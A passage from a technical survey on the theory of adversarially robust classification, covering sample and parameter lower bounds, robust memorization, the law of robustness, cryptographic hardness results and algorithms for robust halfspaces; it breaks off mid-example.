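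Prach and Lampert also show that exponentially many examples are always enough. If some classifier withstands every ℓ∞ perturbation of size δ on data in the d-dimensional unit cube, then the nearest-neighbour rule reaches 99% robust accuracy at radius δ/2 from 37 × (1/δ)^d examples, with 1/δ rounded up to a whole number. The proof divides the cube into boxes with sides of at most δ. With 37 times as many examples as boxes, the chance that a test point lands in a box with no training examples is less than 1%.

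As in the Gaussian model, unlabelled inputs can replace most of the labelled ones. But the learner still needs inputs from most of the cells, so the total number of inputs remains of order M.

These bounds are consistent with the 2026 theorems of Montasser and of Hanneke and Shaeiri, in which the number of examples is only proportional to the VC dimension. A family that contains a perfectly robust classifier for every labelling has to produce all 2^M patterns on the flattened grid, so its VC dimension is at least M, and the number of examples in the theorems is then also of order M. Halfspaces in 10 dimensions have a VC dimension of only 11, but the theorems compare the learner's error with that of the best halfspace, which has a robust error above 49% for nearly every random labelling of the 5⁹ cells.

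### How much depends on arbitrary labels

The lower bounds depend on the labels having no pattern. If the label depended only on whether the first coordinate is above or below 1/2, a halfspace could classify the grid robustly as long as every cell was more than r from the boundary. Almost all of the 2^M labellings are hard, because few labellings have short descriptions, but the ones that matter in practice need not be typical.

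Nakkiran, like Prach and Lampert, points to human vision to argue that robust image classifiers exist. A brain has far fewer than 10⁹¹ connections, so the difficulty of robust image classification cannot come from needing a table as large as the one in the theorem.

Li and Li restate the lower bound for a wider class of data in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training from Two Theoretical Views* (2023). Instead of linear separability, they assume that a network with a number of parameters polynomial in the dimension can classify the data accurately. The labels are no less arbitrary, because they again prove only that a hard distribution exists, and the grid already satisfies the wider assumption.

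### Is the faint coordinate realistic?

The result holds even when the halfspace's margin is as large as the adversary's radius. In the proof sketch by Li and colleagues, s can be arbitrarily small, which makes the margin vanishingly small. But the proof works for every s up to r, and their full proof for the ℓ∞ norm uses s = r, which makes the margin equal to the radius. Any larger margin would make the halfspace robust. A small s makes the result broader, because the same data is then hard at every radius from s up to half the class distance. With s = r, the halfspace still withstands any perturbation smaller than r.

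Real images contain faint but useful signals. Prach and Lampert split CIFAR-10 images into 3,072 principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. After they removed the first 512, only about 2% of the variance remained, yet an ordinary network trained on what was left still reached about 85% test accuracy. The last 1,024 components hold 0.02% of the variance, and a network trained on them alone reached 39%, compared with 10% for guessing.

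The strong directions behaved somewhat like the grid coordinates. The first 16 components account for 72% of the variance, and a network could fit over 99% of the training labels from them, but its test accuracy was only 43%. Prach and Lampert then kept these 16 components and the faint ones after the first 512, discarding those in between. On this data, an ordinary network reached 86% test accuracy, while a network built for robustness reached 35% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 radius of 0.14. This robust accuracy is poor but well above chance, so the strong components of real images carry information about new images, unlike the cells of a randomly labelled grid.

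A single faint coordinate has another unrealistic feature, which is that random noise can disturb it. In Nakkiran's basic example, uniform noise of up to r in every coordinate makes the simple halfspace wrong a quarter of the time. Image classifiers usually survive random noise of the size that an adversary uses. Nakkiran therefore gives a second version with 4n coordinates, each of which looks uniformly random between 0 and 1 on its own. The faint signal appears in n pairs of the form

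(aᵢ, aᵢ + 2r·g(z))

where aᵢ is random and values above 1 wrap around to 0. Another n pairs encode the bits of z in the same way, but with a shift of 1/2, which is too large for the adversary to hide. The simple classifier answers 1 if any of the first n gaps is at least 2r. Under random noise, each gap passes this test about half the time when the label is 1 and almost never when it is 0, so the classifier misses a label of 1 with probability about 2^(−n). The adversary closes all the gaps at once by moving the two members of each pair towards each other by r.

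This version works only if distances also wrap around, so that 0.98 is 0.04 away from 0.02. Under the ordinary ℓ∞ distance, which Nakkiran's definition uses, some pairs reveal the label. At r = 0.1, the pair (0.95, 0.15) can occur only with the label 1, and no permitted perturbation makes its two values nearly equal. With many pairs, at least one will almost certainly wrap around in this way, and a classifier that checks for such pairs is simple and robust.

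A simpler change is to replace the faint coordinate with 100 copies of it, each equal to r for one class and −r for the other. This avoids the problem and keeps the data linearly separable. The halfspace that sums the copies gives scores of 100r and −100r, and uniform noise of up to r per coordinate shifts these by only about 6r. An ℓ∞ adversary with radius r can still set all 100 copies to zero. The same change works for the grid of Li and colleagues, so their lower bound does not depend on a signal that random noise would destroy.

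### Data with fewer effective dimensions

Images fill very little of pixel space, since almost every random array of pixels looks like static. A common hypothesis is that they lie near a manifold, a possibly curved surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. The number of dimensions of this surface, k, is the intrinsic dimension of the data. Li and colleagues prove bounds for such data under an ℓ∞ adversary:

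- For suitably regular manifolds, a network with about (√d/(D/2 − r))^(k′) parameters is enough for zero robust error, where k′ is of order k log d.
- On some pairs of sets, every network with fewer than about (1/(D√(d/k)))^(k/2) parameters has a robust error above a positive constant.

Up to logarithms, k replaces d in both exponents. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimate k for image datasets from how quickly the distance to an image's nearest neighbours grows as they include more neighbours. Depending on the number of neighbours, they find 7 to 13 dimensions for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs.

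With these values, the lower bound is almost uninformative. At r = 8/255, a robust classifier for CIFAR-10 can exist only if D is at least about 0.063, so the bound is at most about 150 parameters, ignoring constants. For MNIST at r = 0.1, it is below 1. The upper bound is no more informative. For MNIST with k = 10, D = 0.2 and r = 0.05, it is around 10¹⁸³ if the hidden constant in k′ is 1. The lower bound also does not require the two sets to be linearly separable, so it does not by itself establish a gap between robust and standard classification.

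The flat grid gives a more useful worst case. Use k − 1 coordinates for the cells and one for the faint label, and hold all other pixels constant. The data is then linearly separable and lies in k dimensions. With five values per axis and random labels, a robust error of 10% requires the following:

| Intrinsic dimension k | Cells | Training examples | Size of the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (lowest MNIST estimate) | 15,625 | 25,000 | 1 kilobyte |
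| 13 (highest MNIST estimate) | 2.4 × 10⁸ | 3.9 × 10⁸ | 16 megabytes |
| 26 (highest CIFAR-10 estimate) | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 20 million gigabytes |
| 43 (highest ImageNet estimate) | 2.3 × 10²⁹ | 3.7 × 10²⁹ | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ gigabytes |

Across the estimates of k for MNIST alone, the task ranges from trivial to needing thousands of times more examples than the data set contains. At k = 13, the classifier would still fit easily on a phone, so the amount of data would be a tighter constraint than the classifier's size.

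Other estimators widen the range further. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2025) applies eight methods to MNIST images of the digit 1. Seven give values between about 8 and 15, and the eighth gives 85. That method is probably unreliable, because it also gives 26 for a set of rendered faces that vary in only three ways, two for camera position and one for lighting.

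Experimental evidence supports using k instead of d, at least for standard learning. Pope and colleagues generated images of two dog breeds with a network whose number of free inputs they could control. Classifiers needed more examples when there were more free inputs, but enlarging the images while keeping the number of free inputs fixed had little effect on how many examples they needed.

An adversary can move an image off the manifold, which creates a difficulty for robust learning that standard learning does not have. The upper bound by Li and colleagues excludes such images by definition. For a flat manifold and an ℓ2 adversary, this restriction matters little, because a classifier can first project its input onto the manifold. The projection takes at most about 2kd extra parameters and never increases an ℓ2 distance, so adding it to any classifier that is robust on the manifold makes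 that classifier robust off it too.

Ordinary training does not find this projection. *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (2023) proves that two-layer networks trained on data in a subspace have adversarial perturbations perpendicular to that subspace. Training on such data never changes the perpendicular part of the first-layer weights, so an adversary can exploit the random values left over from initialization. Smaller starting weights, or a penalty on large weights during training, make the network robust in those directions without adding parameters.

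## Fitting the training set robustly is much cheaper

The networks in the previous section had to be enormous because they had to be robust on inputs outside the training set. Robust memorization takes far fewer parameters, because the network only has to give the right label to every training point and to everything within distance r of it. The number needed grows polynomially with the number of points and the dimension, even when the labels are random.

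### Storing a ball around every training point

For an ℓ∞ adversary, one can write such a network down. Suppose there are N training points, points with different labels are at least D apart, and r is below D/2. Define a switch

g(t) = (ReLU(D − r − t) − ReLU(r − t)) / (D − 2r)

where ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The switch equals 1 for t up to r and 0 for t from D − r upwards. The network computes the distance t from its input to each training point, multiplies each g(t) by that point's label and adds up the results. If an adversary moves a training point by at most r, that point's switch stays at 1. Every training point with the other label is at least D − r away, so its switch is 0 and the sum has the right sign.

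ReLU units can compute ℓ∞ distances exactly, because |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z) and max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). This takes a few units per coordinate and training point, so the network has a small multiple of N·d parameters. Li and colleagues prove that about N·d parameters are enough for both the ℓ2 and the ℓ∞ norm when r is less than a quarter of the class distance. They also prove a lower bound of order √(N·d). For the CIFAR-10 training set, with N = 50,000 and d = 3072, the upper bound is about 1.5 × 10⁸ parameters and the lower bound about 12,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

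Memorization without robustness takes even fewer parameters. According to *The Cost of Robustness* (Kim, Moon and Yun, 2025), a ReLU network needs about √N parameters to fit any N distinct points, and that many are enough, up to logarithmic factors. For 50,000 points, √N is about 224. Since 50,000 arbitrary binary labels contain 50,000 bits, each parameter would have to hold about 224 bits, so these small networks need very precise weights.

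### How the cost depends on the radius

Kim and colleagues express the cost of robust memorization in terms of the ratio

ρ = r / (D/2)

which compares the perturbation radius with half the class distance. At ρ = 1, balls with different labels can touch, and no continuous function can memorize them all. For the ℓ2 norm, the following numbers of parameters are enough, up to logarithms and an extra d for the connections to the input:

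| Ratio ρ | Parameters | Range of ρ for N = 50,000, d = 3072 |
|---|---|---|
| up to 1/(5N√d) | √N | up to 0.00000007 |
| from there to 1/(5√d) | N·d^(1/4)·√ρ | up to 0.0036 |
| above 1/(5√d) | N·d²·ρ⁴ | up to 1 |

In the first row, robust memorization needs no more parameters than ordinary memorization. But for a training set the size of CIFAR-10, the radius would have to be less than a ten-millionth of half the class distance, which is far too small to be useful in practice.

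The guarantee in the second row is weaker because the network may mislabel an arbitrarily small fraction of each ball. Random perturbations would almost never land in that fraction, but an adversary could search for it, so the robust training error as defined here need not be zero. Kim and colleagues can remove these mistakes if the network can also use units whose output jumps from 0 to 1.

The constructions start by projecting the data onto k dimensions. A suitable projection shrinks the distances between points by a factor of about √(k/d), but not the radius of the balls. Balls with different labels therefore stay apart only if ρ is below about √(k/d), which requires k to be about ρ²d. A layer with ρ²d inputs and ρ²d outputs has ρ⁴d² weights, and the third row allows for about N such layers. For very small ρ, on the order of log N dimensions are enough. The network can then divide the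 projected space into grid cells, number them and memorize one label per cell.

At ρ = 1/2, the formula in the third row gives 3 × 10¹⁰ parameters for CIFAR-10, far more than N·d. Kim and colleagues count every weight, including those set to zero, while Li and colleagues count only nonzero ones.

Part of the lower bound by Kim and colleagues comes from a linearly separable data set. It consists of the origin, with one label, and the d unit vectors e₁, ..., e_d, with the other. The class distance is 1. A single hyperplane separates the classes, but its margin is at most 1/(2√d), so it is robust only for ρ below 1/√d.

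For larger ρ, the first layer of a ReLU network needs at least ρ²d units. If it has k units, its weights map some (d − k)-dimensional subspace to zero, and at least one unit vector lies within √(k/d) of this subspace. When √(k/d) is less than ρ, an adversary can move that unit vector and the origin so that their difference lies in the subspace. The first layer then gives the same output for both, so the network cannot assign them to different classes.

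With d = 3072 and ρ = 1/2, the first layer needs 768 units and about 2.4 million weights, while an accurate halfspace has 3,073 parameters. Robustness on this data therefore requires a larger model, even with only 3,073 points to fit, but the increase is polynomial rather than exponential.

The bound of √(N·d) comes from pairs of training points with opposite labels. The two points in a pair are t·s and −t·s, where every entry of s is 1/√d or −1/√d. For each coordinate j, the point (t/√d)·e_j is at distance t√(1 − 1/d) from the training point whose j-th entry is positive. If ρ is greater than √(1 − 1/d), this point lies inside that training point's ball and must have the same label. Changing the signs in s produces all 2^d labellings of these d points. With N/2 such pairs, the networks must be able to label about N·d/2 points in every possible way. The previous section's bound on the VC dimension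 of ReLU networks implies that this takes at least on the order of √(N·d) parameters.

For d = 3072, this argument needs ρ to be above 0.9998. For smaller ρ, it can use only about 1/(1 − ρ²) coordinates per pair, and the bound falls to √(N/(1 − ρ²)). At ρ = 1/2, that bound is only 15% above √N, and the width of the first layer gives a stronger one.

### An accurate classifier with stored balls

Robust memorization does not rule out accuracy on new inputs. Li and Li (2025), in *On the Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, the published version of their 2023 paper, combine an ordinary accurate classifier c with stored training points:

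- If the input is within r of a training point, output the label of that training point.
- Otherwise, output c(x).

If the class distance is more than 2r, balls with different labels do not overlap, so the rule is well defined. It has three properties:

- **Its standard error is no higher than that of c.** A new, unaltered input that lands in a stored ball has the same label as the training point, because inputs of the other class are more than 2r away. Outside the balls, the classifier agrees with c.
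- **Its robust training error is zero.** Perturbing a training point by at most r leaves it inside its own ball.
- **Its robust error on new inputs can be almost as high as that of c.** In high dimensions, most new inputs are far from every training point, so the adversary is usually attacking c.

On the randomly labelled grid from the previous section, fitting the training set robustly can take far fewer parameters than classifying new inputs robustly. One example has 40 dimensions, a class distance of 0.2, a faint coordinate that the adversary can overwrite, and 100,000 training examples. The halfspace that uses the faint coordinate has 41 parameters and no standard error. Adding the stored balls takes about 4 million more numbers and reduces the robust training error to zero. But the grid has 5³⁹ cells, so almost all new inputs fall in cells that the training set doesn't cover, and the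 robust error on new inputs is essentially 100%. For some labelling of the grid, a classifier with a robust error of at most 10% would need at least 3 × 10²⁵ parameters of 32 bits each.

Li and Li prove that if an accurate network has a number of parameters polynomial in d, then the version with stored balls needs only about N·d more. This gives the following order of sizes in the worst case:

accurate classifier: polynomial in d

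accurate classifier that robustly memorizes the training set: polynomial in d, plus about N·d

robust classifier: exponential in d

They suggest that this order may explain why adversarial training reaches low robust training error but not low robust test error, since a model may be large enough for the second kind of classifier but too small for the third. But we cannot tell from the sizes which classifier training will find.

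### How adversarial training can end up memorizing

Li and Li also analyze training on a simplified model of images. Each input consists of several patches, one of which contains the signal αyw*, where w* is a fixed unit vector, y is the label and α is the signal strength. The other patches contain Gaussian noise perpendicular to w*. The adversary may change only the signal patch, and only along w*. The perturbation radius is slightly less than α, so the adversary can erase nearly all of the signal but cannot reverse it.

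The learner is a two-layer convolutional network that applies the same filters to every patch and raises their outputs to a power such as 3. Li and Li prove that adversarial training by gradient descent goes through three phases:

1. The filters align with the signal until it is strong enough to classify the unperturbed training examples.
2. This growth nearly stops. The unperturbed examples are already correct, and the perturbed ones contain so little signal that they hardly affect the filters in that direction.
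3. The filters align with the noise in individual training examples until the network can recognize each example by its noise, which the adversary cannot change.

At the end of training, the standard error and the robust training error are close to zero, but the robust error on new inputs is at least about 1/2. A new input has different noise from the training inputs, so once the adversary weakens the input's signal, the network can't classify it reliably.

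The network is large enough to avoid this failure. If every filter pointed along w*, the noise patches would contribute nothing and the remaining signal would always have the right sign, so the same network would have zero robust error. Even a halfspace with weights w* in every patch would withstand this adversary. In the theorem, gradient descent fails to find a simple robust solution that exists, whereas in the exponential lower bound no small robust solution exists.

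The result depends on a radius very close to the signal strength. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that adversarial training can fit its training set and still generalize robustly when the radius is smaller than the signal strength by a logarithmic factor and there is enough data and signal. When the radius exceeds the signal strength, no classifier can achieve useful robust accuracy.

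Li and Li test their theorem on synthetic data with 20 training examples. The trained network had a standard error of 1.5% and a robust training error of 0%, but a robust test error of 82.5%. This supports the theorem less strongly than it appears to, because they set both the radius and the signal strength to 10. At that radius, the adversary can erase the signal completely, so no classifier can have a robust error below 50%. The experiment shows that the network can memorize its training examples robustly, but most of its robust test error was unavoidable.

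### Larger networks on real images

Li and Li also trained networks of different sizes on real images, using ℓ∞ radii of 0.3 for MNIST and 8/255 for CIFAR-10. The size factor multiplies the number of filters, so doubling it roughly quadruples the number of weights in most layers. Robust accuracy on the training set rose with size:

| Data set | Size factor | Robust training accuracy |
|---|---|---|
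| MNIST | 1, 4 and 8 | 11.7% |
| MNIST | 12 | 99.3% |
| MNIST | 16 | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 64.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 79.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 99.6% |

The three smallest MNIST networks gave every image the same label after adversarial training, although ordinary training made networks of the same size accurate. This fits the claim that robust memorization takes more parameters than accuracy. However, the small networks may have robust weight settings that adversarial training failed to find.

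As the networks grew, the robust training error fell first, while the robust generalization gap stayed large and began to shrink only at larger sizes. We would expect this order if robust memorization takes fewer parameters than robust generalization. But the gap did shrink at ordinary network sizes, which suggests that real images are much easier than the worst case.

More direct evidence that networks store balls around training images comes from how quickly the loss changes near an image. In networks that Li and Li trained adversarially, the loss was nearly flat within the training radius of the training images and very steep beyond it. As training continued on CIFAR-10, the loss became flatter around training images but steeper around test images, so the stability gained around training images did not extend to new ones.

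### The law of robustness

A different line of work asks how smooth a network of a given size can be if it fits noisy data. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, measure smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the largest factor by which the network can stretch an ℓ2 distance. They consider N training examples with labels between −1 and 1. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known, so it is the lowest mean squared error any predictor can achieve on new data. If a network with p parameters has a mean squared error of at most σ² − ε on the training set, then with high probability

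L ≥ (ε/σ) × √(N·d/p)

up to constants and logarithms. The inputs are scaled to have length about 1. With N = 50,000, d = 3072 and ε/σ of about 1, a network with 50,000 parameters must have a Lipschitz constant of order 55. A constant of order 1 requires about 1.5 × 10⁸ parameters, the same N·d as in robust memorization.

The proof assumes isoperimetry, which means that a function with a small Lipschitz constant is close to its average on almost all inputs. High-dimensional Gaussians and uniform distributions on spheres have this property. Suppose the labels are random, +1 or −1, and fix a function with Lipschitz constant L before drawing the data. The function cannot often be near both +1 and −1, so for at least one of these labels, the probability that it is near that label on a random input is at most about e^(−d/L²). About half the training examples have that label, so the probability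 that the function fits all N examples is at most about e^(−N·d/L²). A family with p parameters of moderate size behaves roughly like e^p separate functions, so we can expect one of them to fit only if p is at least about N·d/L², which rearranges to the law.

Bubeck and Sellke show that the bound is nearly the best possible. Random points on a high-dimensional sphere are usually more than 1 apart, so a smooth bump of height +1 or −1 can be centered on each training point without changing the function's value at the others. The sum of these bumps fits every label with a Lipschitz constant of order 1 and has N(d + 1) parameters.

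The law applies to networks that fit a noisy training set, whether or not they do well on new data, so it is not about robust test error. In the same construction with random labels, the bumps fit the training set smoothly, yet every classifier is wrong on half of all new inputs. The law also requires noise. If a halfspace determines every label, as in linearly separable data, then σ² is zero and no network can fit below the noise level. The law therefore gives no lower bound for the linearly separable grid, even though the grid is exponentially hard to classify robustly.

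Even so, Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with experiments on MNIST, in what they call a highly speculative discussion. Robust test accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. If the number of pixels is replaced by an effective dimension between 15 and 150, the law predicts between 1 million and 10 million parameters.

"A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry" estimates that robust networks for ImageNet would need 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, compared with 10⁸ to 10⁹ in the robust networks of the time. This assumes that the images have an effective dimension of roughly 2,000. Pope and colleagues' highest estimate of the dimension is 43. Multiplying that by the number of training images gives only about 6 × 10⁸ parameters, which those networks already had. The prediction therefore depends mainly on the effective dimension, which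 is unknown.

Later work has relaxed the assumptions. The original proof assumes a limit on the size of the weights, and Bubeck and Sellke show that three-layer networks can violate the law without one. In *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights*, Shmalo (2026) proves the law, up to one logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with ReLU or other piecewise-linear units and weights of any size. In *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates*, Peter (2026) extends the law to distributions with heavier tails than isoperimetry allows, provided the network is not too large relative to the training set.

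Without such an assumption on the inputs, the guarantee becomes much weaker. Wu, Huang and Zhang (2022), in *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, conclude that order N parameters may then be enough for a smooth fit. They also prove a bound of order N^(1/d) that does not depend on the number of parameters. For CIFAR-10, N^(1/d) is 1.004, so this bound allows very smooth functions.

### From smooth fitting to robust test error

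Bubeck and Sellke called the relationship between training error, the Lipschitz constant and robust test error "a fantastic open problem". *Does Order Matter* takes a step towards solving it for squared loss. Suppose a function with Lipschitz constant L has a mean squared error of σ² − ε on the training set. An adversary with radius r can change its output by at most Lr, so its robust training loss is at most (√(σ² − ε) + Lr)². On new inputs, the robust loss is at least σ², because no function can predict the noise. Therefore

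robust generalization gap ≥ σ² − (√(σ² − ε) + Lr)²

where the gap is now a difference between losses instead of error rates. For σ² = 1, a training loss of 0.25 and Lr = 0.1, the gap is at least 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. So a function that fits noisy labels smoothly must have a robust generalization gap.

But this gap comes from fitting noise, not from the adversary. The lower bound is largest at r = 0, where it equals ε = 0.75 in the example and describes ordinary overfitting. It therefore doesn't explain why a network can have low standard error but high robust error on the same new inputs. When labels are noiseless, as they are for linearly separable data, the bound is never positive.

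*Does Order Matter* then uses the gap to derive lower bounds on L. For the class of all functions with a given Lipschitz constant, the bound is still of order N^(1/d), as in the work of Wu, Huang and Zhang. For only those functions with small robust loss, the bound also depends on the perturbation radius. Neither bound involves the number of parameters, so they don't establish how large a network must be to have low robust test error.

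## Whether an algorithm finds the robust classifier

In the patch model of Li and Li, adversarial training produced a network that memorized its training set, although the same network could have been robust with different weights. A learning algorithm can fail to find a small robust classifier even when the training examples are enough to identify it. The search may take too long, or the algorithm may select another classifier that fits the training set equally well.

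### Robust classifiers that take too long to find

In the known examples of slow learning, the designer starts with two classes that no fast algorithm can learn to tell apart, then adds one coordinate that reveals the label. The data is then linearly separable, and a threshold on the new coordinate has a standard error of 0. An adversary who erases that coordinate leaves the learner with the original problem. Nakkiran's example with a hard function has the same form, but its robust classifier is too slow to run. In the following tasks, a fast robust classifier exists but is slow to learn.

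In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) construct two classes of points with d coordinates plus an added one. The added coordinate is 0 for one class and a small number ρ for the other. The remaining d coordinates are Gaussian noise, except along k secret directions, where each class has its own distribution. Both distributions match a Gaussian in their mean, variance and averages of higher powers, up to the m-th.

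The case m = 3 shows how this is possible. Let one class take the values 1 and −1 with equal probability, and let the other take 0 with probability 2/3 and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, average square 1 and average cube 0, like a standard Gaussian. Yet the values of one class are at least 0.7 away from those of the other. Anyone who knows the secret directions can classify an input by measuring it along them and checking which class's values it is close to. Over k directions, the gaps add up to an ℓ2 distance of order √(k/m), which makes this classifier robust.

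About d examples are enough to identify the directions, but the obvious method tests every candidate, and the number of candidates is exponential in a power of d. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn prove that a large class of algorithms, called statistical query algorithms, cannot do much better. These algorithms use queries instead of individual examples. Each query specifies a function and returns its average over the distribution, correct up to a small error. Most common methods can work this way, including logistic regression and stochastic gradient descent. To learn a classifier that is robust at any radius above ρ, a statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries, even if the errors in the answers are exponentially small. The proof requires no unproven assumption, but it does not cover other kinds of algorithms, such as the nearest-neighbour rule.

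*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that, under a cryptographic assumption, no polynomial-time algorithm can find the robust classifier for a task whose inputs are strings of bits. In one class, all the bits are random. In the other, the string starts with a random seed, and the Blum–Blum–Shub generator computes the remaining bits from it. The generator converts the seed to a square modulo N, where N is the product of two large primes. It then repeatedly takes the square root modulo N that is itself a square, and outputs 1 for each odd root and 0 for each even one. With N = 77 and a starting value of 4, the first root is 9, because 9² = 81 leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 77. The next roots are 25, 16 and 4, so the output begins 1, 1, 0, 0.

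A classifier that has the two prime factors of N can easily compute these roots, so it can recompute the bits from the seed and compare. Without the factors, no fast algorithm can tell the bits from random ones if the quadratic residuosity assumption holds. This is the assumption that no polynomial-time algorithm can recognize squares modulo N among numbers that pass the simple tests for being a square. Because the factors are the same for every input, a number of examples proportional to their length in bits is enough to identify them in principle.

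This classifier needs an exact copy of the seed. *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan, 2019) points out that if the adversary can flip bits, the classifier has to try every possible set of flips, which is fast only when the adversary can flip at most a fixed number of bits. An ℓ∞ adversary with a radius below 1/2 does not cause this problem, because rounding restores every bit. It can still erase the label coordinate if the coordinate's two values are close enough together.

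Degwekar and colleagues avoid the problem for bit flips as well, and they need a weaker assumption. They use a pseudorandom function F, which turns a secret key and a string x into one bit. Without the key, no fast algorithm can distinguish its outputs from coin flips. The two classes are

(0, code for x followed by F(x)) and (1, code for x followed by 1 − F(x))

where the code is an error-correcting code, a redundant encoding from which one can recover the message after some bits have changed. The easy rule reads the first bit. Once the adversary has erased it, the learner has to predict F(x) for strings it has never seen. A classifier that contains the key can decode the message, compute F(x) and compare, even if the adversary has flipped one bit in eight. Pseudorandom functions exist if one-way functions do, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert. Almost all of modern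 cryptography depends on this assumption.

The pseudorandom function plays the same role as the random labels in the grid of Li and colleagues, but a short key generates all its labels, so the classifier is small and a few hundred examples identify it. With a 256-bit key, each wrong key agrees with a given example about half the time, so after 300 examples the chance that any wrong key still fits all of them is about 2^(−44). Computation is therefore the only remaining obstacle, rather than capacity or data. A learner that tested 10¹⁸ keys per second would need about 10⁵¹ years to try them all.

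A second construction by Degwekar and colleagues uses random linear codes. One class consists of codewords, and the other of codewords with every bit flipped. Solving linear equations modulo 2 tells them apart, but a little random noise turns the task into learning parity with noise, which cryptographers believe is hard. Even a learner that can generate new examples of both classes may be unable to classify them robustly. In each class, the strings almost always average to (1/2, ..., 1/2), so the convex hulls overlap and no hyperplane separates the classes. Adding a coordinate containing the label would make them linearly separable.

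Degwekar and colleagues prove that any task with a fast robust classifier that no fast algorithm can learn would yield a one-way function. The perturbed inputs of the two classes would have very different distributions that no fast algorithm could tell apart, and one can build a one-way function from such a pair. They would be very surprised if photographs turned out to be a source of cryptography, and they suggest that fast learning algorithms for natural tasks may exist but not have been discovered yet.

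That argument applies only to a strong form of hardness, in which a single efficient adversary reduces every efficiently learned classifier to guessing. Robust image classifiers already do far better than guessing, so their tasks are not hard in this sense. Efficient algorithms could still reach a robust error of 25% on some task but not 5%, and the theorem would not apply to that task.

### Finding a robust halfspace

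None of these tasks can have a robust halfspace if the hardness results hold, because an algorithm can find robust halfspaces quickly. For an ℓ∞ adversary, linear programming is enough. Introduce an extra variable uⱼ for the absolute value of each weight wⱼ, and look for numbers that satisfy

yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) − r(u₁ + ... + u_d) ≥ 1 for every training example

−uⱼ ≤ wⱼ ≤ uⱼ for every coordinate

The subtracted term is at least as large as the most an adversary can lower the score, so any solution is robust on the training set. If a robust halfspace exists, scaling up its weights gives a solution. For 784-pixel images, there are 1,569 variables, one constraint for each training example, and only 1,568 more constraints to account for the adversary.

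*Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* extends this to general perturbation sets, including rotations and translations of an image. The method requires a fast procedure that takes an input x and a point z, and either confirms that z is an allowed perturbation of x or returns a hyperplane with z on one side and all the allowed perturbations on the other. For halfspaces, we can replace any perturbation set with its convex hull, because a halfspace that labels every point in a set correctly also labels all weighted averages of those points correctly.

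The set of robust weight vectors is also convex. The algorithm proposes a vector w and looks for a perturbed training example that w misclassifies. If it finds one, that example rules out every weight vector on one side of a hyperplane, and the algorithm proposes another vector from those that remain. The ellipsoid method chooses the proposals so that the search finishes in polynomial time. The procedure for perturbation sets is also close to necessary, because any fast method for computing the robust error of arbitrary halfspaces can be used to build an approximate version of that procedure.

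Efficient robust learning does not extend far beyond halfspaces. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* cites a 2019 result about classifiers that threshold a quadratic polynomial of the input. These classifiers can be learned efficiently without an adversary. Under a standard assumption close to P ≠ NP, however, learning them against an ℓ∞ adversary is intractable, even when a perfectly robust quadratic classifier exists.

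Wrong labels in the training data make the problem harder, and how much harder depends on the kind of error. Suppose that each label is flipped independently with probability η < 1/2. The usual hinge loss charges an example in proportion to how far its score y(w·x) falls short of a target γ. A flipped label on an input with a large correct score then incurs a large charge, which pulls the halfspace away from the right answer. The noise-tolerant algorithm in *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* also gives a small reward for scores beyond the target:

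loss = (1 − λ)(1 − score/γ) up to the target, and λ(1 − score/γ) beyond it

With λ slightly above η, the rewards for correctly labelled inputs outweigh the penalties for flipped ones, and minimizing the loss works again. If some halfspace is robust at radius r before the labels are flipped, the algorithm finds a halfspace that makes robust mistakes at the smaller radius (1 − c)r on at most a fraction η + ε of the noisy examples, where c can be any positive constant. It runs in polynomial time and works for every ℓp norm.

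If the errors can fall anywhere, finding a halfspace even slightly better than guessing is intractable in general, with or without an adversary. A margin helps, but proper learning, in which the learner must output a halfspace, can still be slow. *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* cites a proof that its running time against an ℓ2 adversary is exponential in 1/r, for inputs of length at most 1. *Nearly Tight Bounds for Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with a Margin* (2019) gives nearly matching upper and lower bounds for proper learners, but leaves open the exact running time for other learners. *The Complexity of Adversarially Robust Proper Learning of Halfspaces with Agnostic Noise* proves that learning in this setting is computationally harder against an ℓ∞ adversary than against any ℓp adversary with 2 ≤ p < ∞.

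### Which separating hyperplane gradient descent chooses

On linearly r-separable data with correct labels, a fast algorithm can thus find a robust halfspace. The most common algorithm may nevertheless return one that is not robust. Consider a distribution with only two inputs, z with the label +1 and −z with the label −1, where

z = (1, 0.1, 0.1, ..., 0.1)

has one entry of 1 followed by 400 entries of 0.1. Two training examples can cover the entire distribution, so more data cannot help. Compare two halfspaces with b = 0 against an ℓ∞ adversary with a radius of 0.2:

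- With w = z, both inputs have a score of 1 + 400 × 0.01 = 5. The absolute weights sum to 41, so the adversary can lower the score by 8.2. The ℓ∞ margin is 5/41, or about 0.12, and the robust error is 1.
- With w = (1, 0, ..., 0), both inputs have a score of 1, and the adversary can lower it by only 0.2. The ℓ∞ margin is 1, and the robust error is 0.

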